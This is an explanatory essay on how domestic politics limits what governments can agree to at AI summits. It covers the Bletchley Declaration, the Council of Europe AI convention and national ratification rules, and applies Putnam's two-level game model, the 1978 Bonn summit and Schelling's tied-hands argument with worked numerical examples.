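# How domestic public pressure shapes what governments can agree to at AI summits

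## What do AI summits produce, and who at home must approve it?

An AI summit is an international meeting at which governments, often joined by the heads of technology companies, discuss how to manage artificial intelligence. The present series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part. Later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The governments that attend answer to legislators, party members, firms and voters at home. Whether pressure from these groups changes what a government can agree to abroad depends first on what kind of text the summit produces and who must approve it.

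### Where governments negotiate about AI

The AI summit series has no charter or permanent staff. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo that drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, describes the series as improvised and heavily dependent on each host's ability to set up the event and extract commitments. Companies attend alongside states. The closing session at Bletchley brought together the British prime minister, the American vice president, the president of the European Commission, the chief executives of leading AI developers and a few civil society groups, according to *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023). Cuéllar attended as president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute.

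The United States and China also discuss AI directly, in meetings between their presidents such as those of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026. These talks need only two governments to agree, but those two have the most to lose from a binding rule. Researchers at Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, argue that Washington has no incentive to constrain its industry by international agreement when it can choose to regulate at home, and that Beijing cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The researchers conclude that both countries find enforceable agreements politically untenable for now.

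Standing international bodies work over longer periods than summits do. In September 2025 the United Nations launched a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is to meet every year. The United States opposed it, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, dealt with the technological gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). The dialogue is a forum for discussion, but the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has drafted a treaty on AI.

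### From declarations to treaties

Most summits end with a declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is the model for declarations at AI summits. It is a soft commitment, meaning a declaration or pledge that creates no legal duty. The governments "affirm", "resolve", "welcome" and "encourage". The text never uses "shall", the word treaty drafters use to impose a duty, and it uses "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times, once before "act". The governments promise to build policies on AI risk, but recognise that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and law. The text has no clause on ratification or entry into force. It ends with a list of the countries "represented", not of signatories, and New Zealand joined almost a year later.

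Accounts of a summit can make its result sound firmer than it is. Cuéllar wrote that governments and companies at Bletchley had jointly committed to test the safety of advanced models before release. The declaration is looser. In it, governments say that developers of the most powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encourage them to be open about their plans.

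A summit can also produce promises by companies. At Seoul in 2024, AI developers from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to adopt frameworks for managing the risks of their own models. They also agreed to present those frameworks in Paris. A company can make such a pledge on its own authority, without a legislature's approval.

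The United States can make binding agreements with other countries in two ways. A treaty, in the constitutional sense, goes to the Senate for a vote. An executive agreement does not need the Senate's treaty vote, although it is equally binding under international law. Velasco and colleagues credit the first summits with a declaration, company pledges, an international scientific report and several national AI safety institutes, none of which is a binding agreement of either kind.

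The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the main example of the binding kind. Work on it began in 2019, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. According to the Council of Europe, the 46 member states negotiated it with the European Union and non-member countries including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, and 68 representatives of civil society, universities, industry and other international organisations took part. Under the convention, each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures that keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties must assess risks, give people whose rights an AI system has violated a remedy, set up independent oversight and report within two years on what they have done.

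The convention's duties have wide gaps. Governments must apply it to public authorities, but for private companies they may choose between applying its rules directly and taking "other appropriate measures". It does not cover national defence or most research and development on systems not yet in use, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. The parties settle disputes by negotiation, and any of them can leave at a few months' notice. The convention is binding in the sense that a state that ignores it breaks international law, but no one can force that state to comply.

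The convention does not bind anyone yet, either. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification by late October 2026. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, but this counts only towards the five because the EU is not a Council of Europe member state. The Council of Europe says the signatories include "all G7 members", but France, Germany and Italy did not sign separately, so this is true only if the EU's signature covers them.

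### Who has to approve

Scholars of international bargaining use "ratification" more broadly than lawyers do, to mean any approval at home that an agreement needs to take effect, from a formal vote to the consent of a ruling party or key firms. A ratifier is a person or body that can give or withhold that approval. Formal approval of a declaration is simple almost everywhere, because the president, prime minister or minister who attends the summit can endorse the text without a vote. The rules for legally binding agreements vary by country.

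In the **United States**, the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. Presidents make most international agreements without this vote. A president can act alone if the subject falls under the president's constitutional powers or a law Congress has already passed. Other executive agreements need a simple majority in both houses of Congress. An agreement that rests on one president's authority is easy for the next to abandon. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention on the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it.

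In the **United Kingdom**, the government can ratify a treaty without a vote of approval from Parliament. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, ministers lay the treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days and may then ratify it unless either House votes against. The House of Commons can block ratification by repeating its objection, but ministers can override the House of Lords by explaining why they wish to go ahead. Parliament may debate the treaty but doesn't have to. The Lords arranged a debate in June 2026 on a convention on war damage claims by Ukraine, which the government had published in April, according to the House of Lords Library (2026).

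The government's greater power is deciding when to put a treaty before Parliament. An agreement on the manipulation of sports competitions, adopted in September 2014, reached Parliament only in June 2026, as UK Parliament's *Council of Europe Convention, adopted at Magglingen/Macolin on 18 September 2014* (2026) shows. The AI convention is also waiting. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked in February 2026 when Britain would ratify it, and the minister replied with a list of the forums in which the country was active, according to Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). Asked again in June, the government front bench described the convention as flexible and as creating no new human rights obligations, and again gave no date, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The delay in Britain therefore comes from ministers not setting a date, which no rule obliges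 them to do, rather than from a hostile vote.

In the **European Union**, the Council, which represents the member governments, decides whether to conclude an agreement. For many subjects, including this one, it first needs the consent of the European Parliament, which can accept or refuse the text but not amend it. Parliament approved the AI convention on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU took twenty months from signature to ratification, which was quick compared with the other signatories. Among the cases described here, this was the only recorded parliamentary vote in which opponents had some prospect of winning.

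**China** has a formal vote too. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, while the cabinet and ministries can approve lesser ones. On 16 July 2026, China's foreign minister signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up an intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Standing Committee approved it on 6 November, as published in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). In *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that 38 countries had become founding members, that China was the first to ratify, and that Xi had proclaimed the organisation's founding in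 July, nearly four months before the legislators voted. The party leadership's approval was the one that mattered, so a campaign aimed at members of the Standing Committee would have come too late and targeted the wrong people.

### How pressure works when there is no vote

Public pressure is the influence that people outside government have on its choices by punishing some and rewarding others. It has three components, which news coverage tends not to distinguish. *Opinion* is the side people favour when polled. *Salience* is how much weight they give the issue when they vote or act. *Mobilisation* is organised, visible action such as marches, petitions, strikes and electoral campaigns.

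Public opinion often differs from what decides votes and from what protesters demand. Most voters in a country might want strict international limits on AI but still choose their party on prices and housing, so a minister who ignored their views on AI would not lose their votes. A few thousand committed people can fill a square in support of a view that most of their neighbours have never considered. A poll showing 70% support for a treaty is therefore evidence only of opinion, unless it also asks about priorities or votes.

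Most summit texts never come before a legislature, so campaigners cannot block them by gathering enough votes, as opponents of a trade treaty can. Supporters also have no vote to win that would bind the next government to the promise. Both sides are left with slower, less direct ways to exert influence.

One route for public pressure runs through the leader who decides whether to endorse the summit text. Legislators can embarrass ministers over that decision, but usually only afterwards, when they cannot reopen the summit. In July 2025, five months after the Paris summit, the Conservative peer Lord Effingham asked the British government why it had refused to sign a declaration that 61 countries had accepted, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Political parties offer another route because they choose leaders and write election promises, though a government may give those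 promises less priority once in office. Chatham House notes that Britain's Labour government pledged to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment.

A declaration about testing dangerous systems achieves little unless governments also pay people to test them. Britain committed £100 million over two years to the AI Safety Institute it announced in 2023, which Chatham House says is less than the big private laboratories spend in a week. Funding gives legislators and campaigners something concrete to ask for, even where the declaration itself gives them no leverage.

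Later legislation may be the most important route, and it can weaken or strengthen a commitment. When the EU ratified the AI convention, it declared that it would apply the convention's rules to private actors through its own AI Act. A month later, on 16 June 2026, the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for a package that postpones the Act's obligations for high-risk systems and adds a ban on AI tools that "undress" people without their consent, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The package changes what the EU's commitment to the convention will require of companies, and from what date, without changing the convention's text.

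Organised business is also a source of domestic pressure. Chatham House cites figures showing that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million. It adds that France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, succeeded in weakening the AI Act's requirements for the large general-purpose models that many products are built on. Firms can have influence even when voters care little about an issue, and may have more of it then. They hold most of the technical information that regulators want, and governments hope for their investment. For a voluntary pledge like the one at Seoul, firms are also the ratifiers, because a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sign without lobbying anyone.

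## How can pressure at home change what a negotiator can accept abroad?

The standard model of how politics at home limits diplomacy comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam. His *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes many international negotiations as two-level games, in which a government bargains with other governments and, at the same time, with the groups at home whose approval it needs. Putnam pictured a leader sitting between two tables, with foreign leaders at one and party figures, officials, interest groups and political advisers at the other. Raising energy prices may make sense at the first table and be disastrous at the second, but the leader has to choose a single policy for both. Putnam developed the model from a summit at which energy prices were a central issue.

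### The Bonn summit of 1978

In the mid-1970s Western economies were recovering slowly from the first oil shock. Jimmy Carter's administration, the weaker economies and many economists wanted the United States, West Germany and Japan to act as "locomotives", stimulating their own economies so that the others would grow too. The German and Japanese governments did not see why they should rescue countries that had managed their economies carelessly. They complained about America's oil imports and the falling dollar, while Carter's energy programme was stuck in Congress. Time's *West Germans fear inflation more than U.S. displeasure* described a tense meeting at which Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, lectured the US Treasury secretary about America's economic "sins".

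The leaders of seven industrial democracies agreed on a package in Bonn on 16 and 17 July 1978. Schmidt promised a stimulus of up to 1% of national output. Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to the world level by the end of 1980, and Takeo Fukuda, the Japanese prime minister, promised new efforts to reach 7% growth. According to Putnam, each leader could agree because a powerful minority in his own government already wanted what the other countries were demanding. Officials in Schmidt's office, his party and the trade unions had argued privately for a stimulus, against the finance ministry, the smaller coalition party, business and the central bank. Schmidt posed as reluctant in public but "let himself be pushed" into a policy he favoured. In Japan, business groups and the trade ministry used American pressure against the finance ministry. American negotiators sometimes invited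 their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil.

Documents from before the summit support part of this account. In June 1978, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance, Secretary of the Treasury Blumenthal* advised Carter to promise action on oil prices by a fixed date. His advisers thought this would give Schmidt the "quid pro quo" he felt he needed to win acceptance of a stimulus at home. Under their plan, Carter would raise prices by administrative action, which needed no new vote, if Congress had not passed an oil tax by the end of the year. In July, Vance, Blumenthal and colleagues warned in *Memorandum to President Carter* that the stronger Carter's statement in Bonn was, the more likely Congress was to pass an amendment taking away his power to impose fees on imported oil.

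The July advice also gives a reason to doubt how much the summit changed. Putnam argued that the governments would very probably not have adopted these policies, at least on that scale and at that time, without an international deal. But Carter's advisers suspected that the German package included measures Bonn would have taken anyway. The American embassy reported that weak economic data and a domestic debate about tax cuts had already made a larger stimulus more likely. Putnam conceded that his claim about what would have happened without a deal was hard to establish.

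The leaders also adjusted the wording to suit their audiences at home. The State Department's *Minutes of the Bonn Economic Summit Meeting* show that Fukuda refused to put the 7% target in the declaration because no other country had given a growth target and he expected criticism in Japan. He accepted a promise that Japan would grow 1.5 percentage points faster than the previous year, although he pointed out that anyone could add that to the previous year's 5.4% and get almost 7%. In the final text, published in The World and Japan Database's *Declaration, Bonn Summit* (1978), the German delegation undertakes only to "propose" its measures to the legislature by the end of August, a promise Schmidt could keep whatever the legislators decided.

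Germany and Japan acted first. In April 1979, Carter decided to phase out oil price controls so that prices would reach the world level by October 1981, about nine months later than he had promised and safely after the 1980 presidential election. Putnam counts almost every Bonn pledge as fulfilled. People on both sides of the argument in Washington told him that the summit promise had been instrumental in Carter's decision.

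After the Bonn agreement, West German inflation rose from about 1% in late 1978 to almost 8% in early 1981, according to *West Germany's Economic Policy* (1987), though a second oil shock occurred during that period. Fischer, Blumenthal and colleagues report in *Macroeconomic Policy* (1988) that many people later saw the agreement as a mistake, and that German policymakers cited it in 1986 when they resisted a similar bargain. An agreement that governments carry out can therefore make the next one harder to approve.

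The pressure at Bonn came mostly from ministries, parties, unions and business groups, and much of it was private. Putnam describes no mass campaign for or against the package. The case shows how a government's domestic supporters and opponents can shape a deal, but it is weak evidence about the effect of marches or petitions.

### Win-sets and the cost of failure

Putnam divides a negotiation into two stages. At Level I, negotiators bargain and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's ratifiers decide whether to accept it. In practice the stages overlap, since negotiators consult people at home before the talks begin, and the expectation of rejection can end talks before anyone votes. In the 1980s, for example, the American and Iranian governments both seemed to favour trading arms for hostages, but their negotiations collapsed as soon as the public learned of them.

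A country's win-set is the set of possible agreements that its ratifiers would accept. Ratifiers must accept or reject the text as it stands, because an amendment would reopen the talks with the other side. They therefore compare it with having no agreement, not with the agreement they would have written themselves. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands war of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements that one government or the other rejected for domestic reasons. Putnam concludes that the win-sets did not overlap at all.

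A larger win-set makes agreement more likely, but it may also lead the other side to ask for more, which is why negotiators sometimes exaggerate their troubles at home. Putnam argues that the size of the win-set depends on the preferences and coalitions of people at home, political institutions, and the negotiators' own strategies.

The less people at home would lose if the talks failed, the smaller the win-set, the range of agreements they would accept. For this reason, Putnam expected large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to sign fewer agreements and to bargain harder over those they did sign.

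Disagreement at home does not always make a deal harder. In an arms negotiation, hardly anyone complains that their own side won too much, so people mainly disagree about how much risk of failure to accept. On economic policy, though, bankers may think a stimulus goes too far while unions think it is too small. Each government may then find allies in the other's country, as happened at Bonn.

Putnam gives an example of how division can enlarge a win-set, the set of deals that could win approval at home. Suppose a country must choose between deal X, deal Y and no deal. Of its voters, 45% prefer X to no deal and no deal to Y. Another 45% prefer Y to no deal and no deal to X. The remaining 10% like Y best but also prefer X to no deal. Either deal would beat no deal by 55% to 45%. If 90% of voters instead preferred X to no deal and no deal to Y, only X could pass. A campaign that unites a country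 behind one demand may thus leave its government with fewer deals it could get approved at home.

When an issue becomes politically prominent, people who worry less about the talks failing often join the argument, and their arrival shrinks the effective win-set. Putnam thought this happened on both sides of the Panama Canal negotiations in the 1970s, and he gives it as one reason most diplomats value secrecy. Woodrow Wilson sought publicity instead in 1919, touring the United States to rally the public behind the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate did not ratify it.

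The size of the win-set depends partly on a country's political institutions and customs. Requiring a two-thirds vote makes it smaller than requiring a simple majority. Strong party discipline widens the range of deals for which a government can expect support, while a custom of seeking broad consensus, as in Japan, narrows it. A central bank that politicians cannot easily overrule has more room to make agreements with other central banks.

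Leaders can also enlarge their win-sets, the range of deals that could be ratified at home. A popular leader can ask supporters to trust a deal they might otherwise oppose. A less popular one may have to win over doubtful ratifiers with side payments, which are benefits offered in exchange for votes. Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects in return for supporting the Panama Canal treaty.

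### Broken promises and foreign allies

A government may fail to keep an agreement that its negotiator meant to carry out because ratifiers at home block it. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as distinct from breaking an agreement because the government no longer wants to comply. In trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of calculating import duties, but Congress refused to approve the change. In 1974, Congress passed a trade law that guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on agreements, partly to reassure other governments that it would not reject individual parts of the next one.

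The fear of involuntary defection, where a leader cannot keep a promise because it fails to win approval at home, can stop a deal even when both leaders are sincere. At Bonn, the other governments wondered whether Carter could deliver on oil. He told the press afterward that each leader had been careful "not to promise more than he can deliver." A partner with doubts may ask for extra concessions to make up for the risk, so even a partner without doubts has a reason to pretend to have them.

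Outsiders often struggle to tell voluntary defection from involuntary defection, because a leader who has changed his mind can blame the legislature. Britain's delay in ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention is not involuntary defection, because Parliament has not blocked ratification.

Side payments can come from abroad too. Their value depends on whose vote they change, so a small concession to an undecided legislator may help more than a large one to a firm supporter. A deal on a second issue can also change votes. Suppose most Americans oppose higher oil prices, but some would accept them in exchange for more export jobs. Congress cannot create those jobs by making the German economy grow, but a president can secure Germany's promise to try to stimulate it. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage and considers it crucial to the Bonn deal.

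However, the economic benefit to Americans was probably modest. Fischer compared twelve economic models and found that a stimulus of 1% of output in all the other rich countries raised American output by only about 0.2% in its second year. If so, the German promise may have mattered more as an argument that Carter's advisers could use than as a source of jobs.

Foreign pressure can also change opinion at home, an effect Putnam calls reverberation. One German who was late to support the stimulus said he had changed his mind when even the cautious Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, supported it. Another welcomed foreign pressure as a "tailwind". Carter used the summit in a similar way. In *Bonn Economic Summit Conference Informal Exchange With Reporters*, he discusses his energy bills and hopes that Congress "will act without delay".

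Negotiators can even seek out the groups whose approval the other side needs. In 1977, Italian unions and left-wing parties opposed the spending cuts that the International Monetary Fund wanted in return for a loan. The fund's negotiator met them and refocused the proposal on investment and recovery, while keeping the fund's short-term demands. The Communist party supported the new version at first, but that support collapsed after its moderates and hardliners quarrelled.

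Pressure from a foreign government can backfire, especially if the public sees that government as an adversary. Putnam thought that backlashes were less common than helpful pressure because governments keep quiet when they expect a backlash. If that is the reason, we can't infer much from the small number of backlashes about what would happen if governments spoke up more often.

### A numerical example

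Suppose countries A and B are negotiating over how strict an AI agreement should be, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (binding limits with inspections). If the talks fail, the outcome is 0. Each country has one ratifier, whose preferred strictness is *p*. The ratifier accepts any deal that is at least as close to *p* as 0 is, which means any deal with a strictness of up to 2*p*.

In country A, *p* is 2, so its ratifier accepts anything up to 4. In country B, *p* is 4, so the limit is 8. Both ratifiers accept any deal up to 4, but deals below 2 make little sense because both would prefer 2. The likely result lies between 2 and 4, and where it falls depends on the bargaining.

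The table shows how different kinds of pressure in country A change the result, with B staying as it is.

| What happens in country A | Deals that both countries accept | Likely range of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure (*p* = 2) | up to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| The ratifier wants stricter rules (*p* = 3) | up to 6 | 3 to 4 |
| Returning with no deal carries a penalty of 1 (*p* = 2) | up to 5 | 2 to 4 |
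| The ratifier fears falling behind a rival (*p* = 1) | up to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| The ratifier wants stricter rules and the public refuses weak deals (*p* = 3) | 3 to 6 | 3 to 4 |
| The public wants stricter rules, but the ratifier ignores it (*p* = 2) | up to 4 | 2 to 4 |

The penalty for failure raises A's limit because A's ratifier now compares each deal with a loss of 3, which is the distance from 2 to 0 plus the penalty of 1. A deal of 5 is exactly 3 away from 2, so it just passes. A side payment worth 1 to the ratifier would have the same effect. Neither changes which deals the ratifier likes best, so the likely range stays the same. Public anger at failure can therefore save talks that might otherwise collapse, but it doesn't make the agreement stricter.

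A preference for strict rules does not by itself explain why a ratifier would refuse a weak deal. A ratifier who wants a strictness of 3 would still prefer 1 to 0. The ratifier will insist on a minimum only if signing a weak deal does political damage in itself, for instance because campaigners would call it a betrayal. In this example, a penalty of 3 for signing any deal below 3 is enough to rule out all those deals.

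The minimum of 3 does no harm while country B is willing to go up to 8. But if fear of a rival cut B's preferred level to 1, B would accept nothing above 2 and the talks would fail. Without the minimum, the two countries could still have agreed on a level up to 2. Whether a public demand prevents a deal can therefore depend on what the other side can accept.

In the last row of the table, opinion in country A may have moved a long way, but the win-set has not changed because the ratifier's preference has not. When there are many ratifiers, the win-set depends on whoever casts the deciding vote. Suppose 100 senators all vote, 67 must approve, and they are ranked from the one who wants the loosest rules to the one who wants the strictest. The 34th senator sets the limit on how strict the treaty can be, because without that vote it has only 66. Making the 80th senator more enthusiastic does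 not change that limit. Neither does a rise in average public support, unless it changes the mind of the 34th senator or of one who wants even looser rules.

### Criticisms of the model

Putnam recognized that leaders have aims of their own, although the simplest version of the model treats them as messengers who want whatever the ratifiers want. Leaders may want a popular success abroad, a policy they cannot get through at home, or what they believe is best for the country. They can also refuse a deal their ratifiers would accept. Putnam estimates that perhaps 80% of the American public and the Senate would have supported the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, which Britain and France could also accept. Wilson blocked the treaty by refusing those reservations.

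Some later scholars complained that Putnam said too little about how leaders use negotiations to get their way at home. He did include this among a leader's motives, and Schmidt at Bonn is an example. But the criticism is partly fair, because most of Putnam's propositions concern how domestic groups limit the leader. If the leader's own wishes count, the range of possible deals is narrower than the overlap between win-sets. Public pressure can then also make a popular deal hard to refuse, because the leader may lose office for rejecting it, and the other government will know this.

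Two-country examples are also a poor guide to a summit. In an endorsement on the UC Press page for *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, a collection of case studies based on the model, the political scientist Robert Keohane praises the book for helping readers understand many "bilateral negotiations". In a larger meeting, a text that everyone signs has to fall within every country's win-set. If a third country in the numerical example accepts nothing above 2, a campaign that raises A's limit from 4 to 6 has no effect on the common text. The other countries can go ahead without the reluctant one, as they did in Paris when Britain declined to sign, but the political question is then whether the agreement is still worth having.

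Negotiations can also involve more than two levels. European Community leaders met in Bremen ten days before the Bonn summit to settle a common position, and some sentences from their document went unchanged into the Bonn declaration, according to Hainsworth in *Coming of Age*. Companies add a further complication because they can work in several countries at once. Putnam noted that a mining company might advise both its home government and the government whose minerals it wanted. He called it a considerable simplification to ignore such links between domestic groups. Ignoring them is an even greater simplification for AI developers, which operate across borders and sign some summit pledges themselves.

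A single scale of strictness cannot show a bargain over several issues. A government might accept inspections of its AI laboratories in exchange for better access to advanced chips, even if its ratifiers would reject inspections alone. Putnam drew a diagram for two issues, with lines joining the combinations that would win the same number of votes. The diagram can show such trades, but it requires much more information about what ratifiers want. He also warned that the group most interested in an issue usually takes the most extreme position on it. If each group sets the government's demands on its own issue, the whole package is almost certain to be unacceptable abroad.

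The numerical example also treats preferences as fixed until some outside pressure changes them, but politicians spend much of their time trying to change them. Putnam quotes a Yugoslav diplomat who was relaxed about opposition to a border settlement in 1954 because the government could "always influence public opinion if it wants to." Democratic leaders have less control, but they can still stir up anger at a foreign country to strengthen their position, and may then be unable to calm it when they need to compromise. A poll taken after such a campaign partly measures the effect of the leader's own message. Because leaders can shape preferences in this way, and because of reverberation, Putnam accepted that researchers cannot work out a country's preferences first and then add the international negotiation.

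An election can also replace the ratifiers between signature and approval, or new events can change their views, so a deal inside the win-set on the day of the summit may fall outside it a year later. In some later versions of the model, the government is an agent for particular people at home, and many agreements are broken because what those people would accept has changed. These versions also predict that a government will try to bypass its ratifiers when it wants a deal they would reject. Carter's plan to raise oil prices by administrative action if Congress did not pass a tax is an example from Bonn.

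The model is also easy to use circularly. An observer can infer from a signed agreement that two governments' win-sets overlapped, and from a failed negotiation that they did not, but neither inference explains the result without separate evidence about the win-sets. Putnam had accused other scholars of a similar fault when they explained foreign policy by the "strength" of a state, which they struggled to measure separately from its success. Bonn is not an independent test of his model either, because he built the model partly to explain that summit.

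The solution is to establish, before the outcome is known, what ratifiers would accept, using their votes, private advice or public commitments. The advice Carter received before Bonn is useful for this reason. But Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in each other's countries, and most American officials did not realise what Schmidt was doing at home. Outsiders' estimates of a win-set, including those based on opinion polls, deserve at least as much caution as the negotiators' judgements.

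## Do governments with their hands tied at home get better terms?

A government whose ratifiers will accept only a few deals runs a greater risk of ending up without one. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that it may also get better terms when it does reach a deal, if the other side can see that it is constrained at home. Political scientists also call this tied-hands claim the Schelling conjecture. Schelling made the argument in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

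### Schelling's house buyer

Schelling imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and a seller who knows this but would take less. Both would prefer many possible prices to no sale, so neither has an obvious place to stop. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller has seen the bet, he can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

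Public opinion can bind a negotiator as the bet does. Schelling observed that governments heading into talks often seem to make public statements designed to stir up opinion against any concession. A negotiator who will be accused of appeasement for every small concession cannot easily make one, and the other side can see why. Union officials do something similar when they convince their members that management can afford $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less. A law can have the same effect. If Congress has fixed the American position and will not meet again in time to change it, the president's negotiators cannot make concessions.

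The tactic works only if the other side knows about the constraint and believes it is real. People at home must also be able to compare the opening demand with the result, so a government that keeps its demands for a summit text private gives up this leverage. Outsiders may also be able to remove the constraint. The seller could pay the third person to cancel the bet, just as a foreign government can win over a hesitant legislator with the side payments Putnam described.

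Schelling also saw that both parties can bind themselves. If two people bargain by letter and each mails a final offer before receiving the other's, they may commit to incompatible positions. He listed stalemate among the risks of all such tactics.

### When the constraint wins and when it wrecks the talks

In the numerical example of countries A and B, where 0 means no agreement, much depends on the other side. In one case, A's ratifier prefers a strictness of 3 and public anger rules out anything lower.

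Suppose B prefers a strictness of 1.5 and accepts anything up to 3. The only possible deal is then 3, which is what A wanted and twice as strict as B wanted. If B instead prefers a strictness of 1, it accepts nothing above 2 and the talks fail. The table compares these results with what would happen if A's public set a lower minimum or none.

| Lowest deal A can sign | If B accepts up to 3 | If B accepts up to 2 |
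|---|---|---|
| No minimum | between 1.5 and 3 | between 1 and 2 |
| 2 | between 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | no deal |

A's negotiator often won't know whether B is flexible. Suppose that the two sides always settle in the middle of the available range, and that A measures its loss by how far the result is from 3. With no minimum, A loses 0.75 if B is flexible (a deal at 2.25) and 1.5 if it is not (a deal at 1.5). With a minimum of 3, A loses nothing if B is flexible and 3 if it is not. The minimum therefore lowers A's expected loss only if the chance that B is flexible is above two in three.

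A minimum of 2 is a better bet. It produces a deal of 2.5 or 2, which is better than A would get with no minimum whether or not B is flexible, and the talks never fail. The stricter minimum beats it only if A is more than 80% sure that B is flexible. A public can therefore help by insisting on somewhat more than its government would otherwise get, but if it insists on everything it wants, the talks may fail because the other country's politics don't allow its government to concede that much.

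The deal at 3 is also fragile. B's ratifier is exactly as far from it as from having no rules, so a small grievance could lead the ratifier to refuse. If B's leader has also made a promise, telling technology firms that B will sign nothing above 2, the talks fail even with the flexible B. Without the two promises, both countries could have accepted any deal up to 3.

### What the formal models add

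Schelling's house buyer knows what the seller will accept, but governments usually have to guess. *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida 1993) turns Putnam's theory into a mathematical model to separate two kinds of ignorance. In one form of the model, negotiators know what the ratifiers at home will accept, although one government may be unsure about the other. A domestic constraint may or may not improve the terms. In the numerical example, a minimum of 1 would not help A because neither version of B would insist on giving A less. The constraint does not endanger ratification, however, because nobody signs a text that the ratifiers are certain to reject.

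In the other version, the ratifiers' preferences are uncertain, so a negotiator can sign a deal that is then rejected at home. This is how involuntary defection arises in the model. The constrained negotiator may still do better on average, so some risk of rejection can be worth taking. In later work, Iida (1996) found that polls taken before the talks can make matters worse. People who know their answers will affect the bargaining have a reason to answer strategically, for example by overstating what they would refuse. Politicians who treat such a poll as a measure of the win-set may then think they have less room than they do.

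Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, asked when a negotiator would be wise to create a constraint by giving somebody at home a veto. He found that a negotiator will not do this when the foreign government is unsure what the negotiator wants and the veto holder's aims are too different from the negotiator's. Such a person might block deals that the negotiator would gladly take. Leaders who encourage a protest movement to gain leverage run much the same risk, because the movement's demands may differ from their own and they cannot easily withdraw its influence later.

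Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, modelled a president and a legislature that disagree about trade. Without an election, the president wins concessions from the foreign country by pointing to a "hawkish" legislature, meaning one more inclined to protect domestic industry, but only if the legislature is not too hawkish. The table shows the same pattern, where a minimum of 2 was safe but a minimum of 3 was not.

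They then added an election, so the president could only estimate what the legislature would want. In this version, a wider split between president and legislature makes rejection more likely, makes the expected agreement more protectionist, and reduces the president's influence over the foreign government. The result goes against Schelling's claim in the conditions most democracies face, since elections are frequent and ratification can take years.

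These models generally constrained only one country. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) constrains both. If one negotiator's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the first gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the second gets a worse one. This supports Schelling but shows that the relative tightness of the two constraints matters. When the governments lack full information about each other, however, the opposite can happen. In Iida's 1996 model, constraints on both sides tend to produce fairly equal deals, so a government has reason to expect that its opponent's domestic troubles will partly offset its own.

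Whether a constraint at home helps also depends on whose votes the leader needs. Earlier models had paid little attention to the leader's own supporters. Tarar (2005), in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, found that an executive elected by the whole nation benefits from a ratification constraint.

Almost all of this work assumes that an agreement needs a formal ratification vote. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) argues that such votes are rare and that leaders are more often constrained by the need to satisfy voters at the next election. This describes AI summits better, since most summit texts never reach a legislature. It also makes the constraint harder for foreign governments to judge, because predicting how many voters will remember a summit declaration two years later is harder than counting likely votes in a senate.

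### Do leaders tie their own hands?

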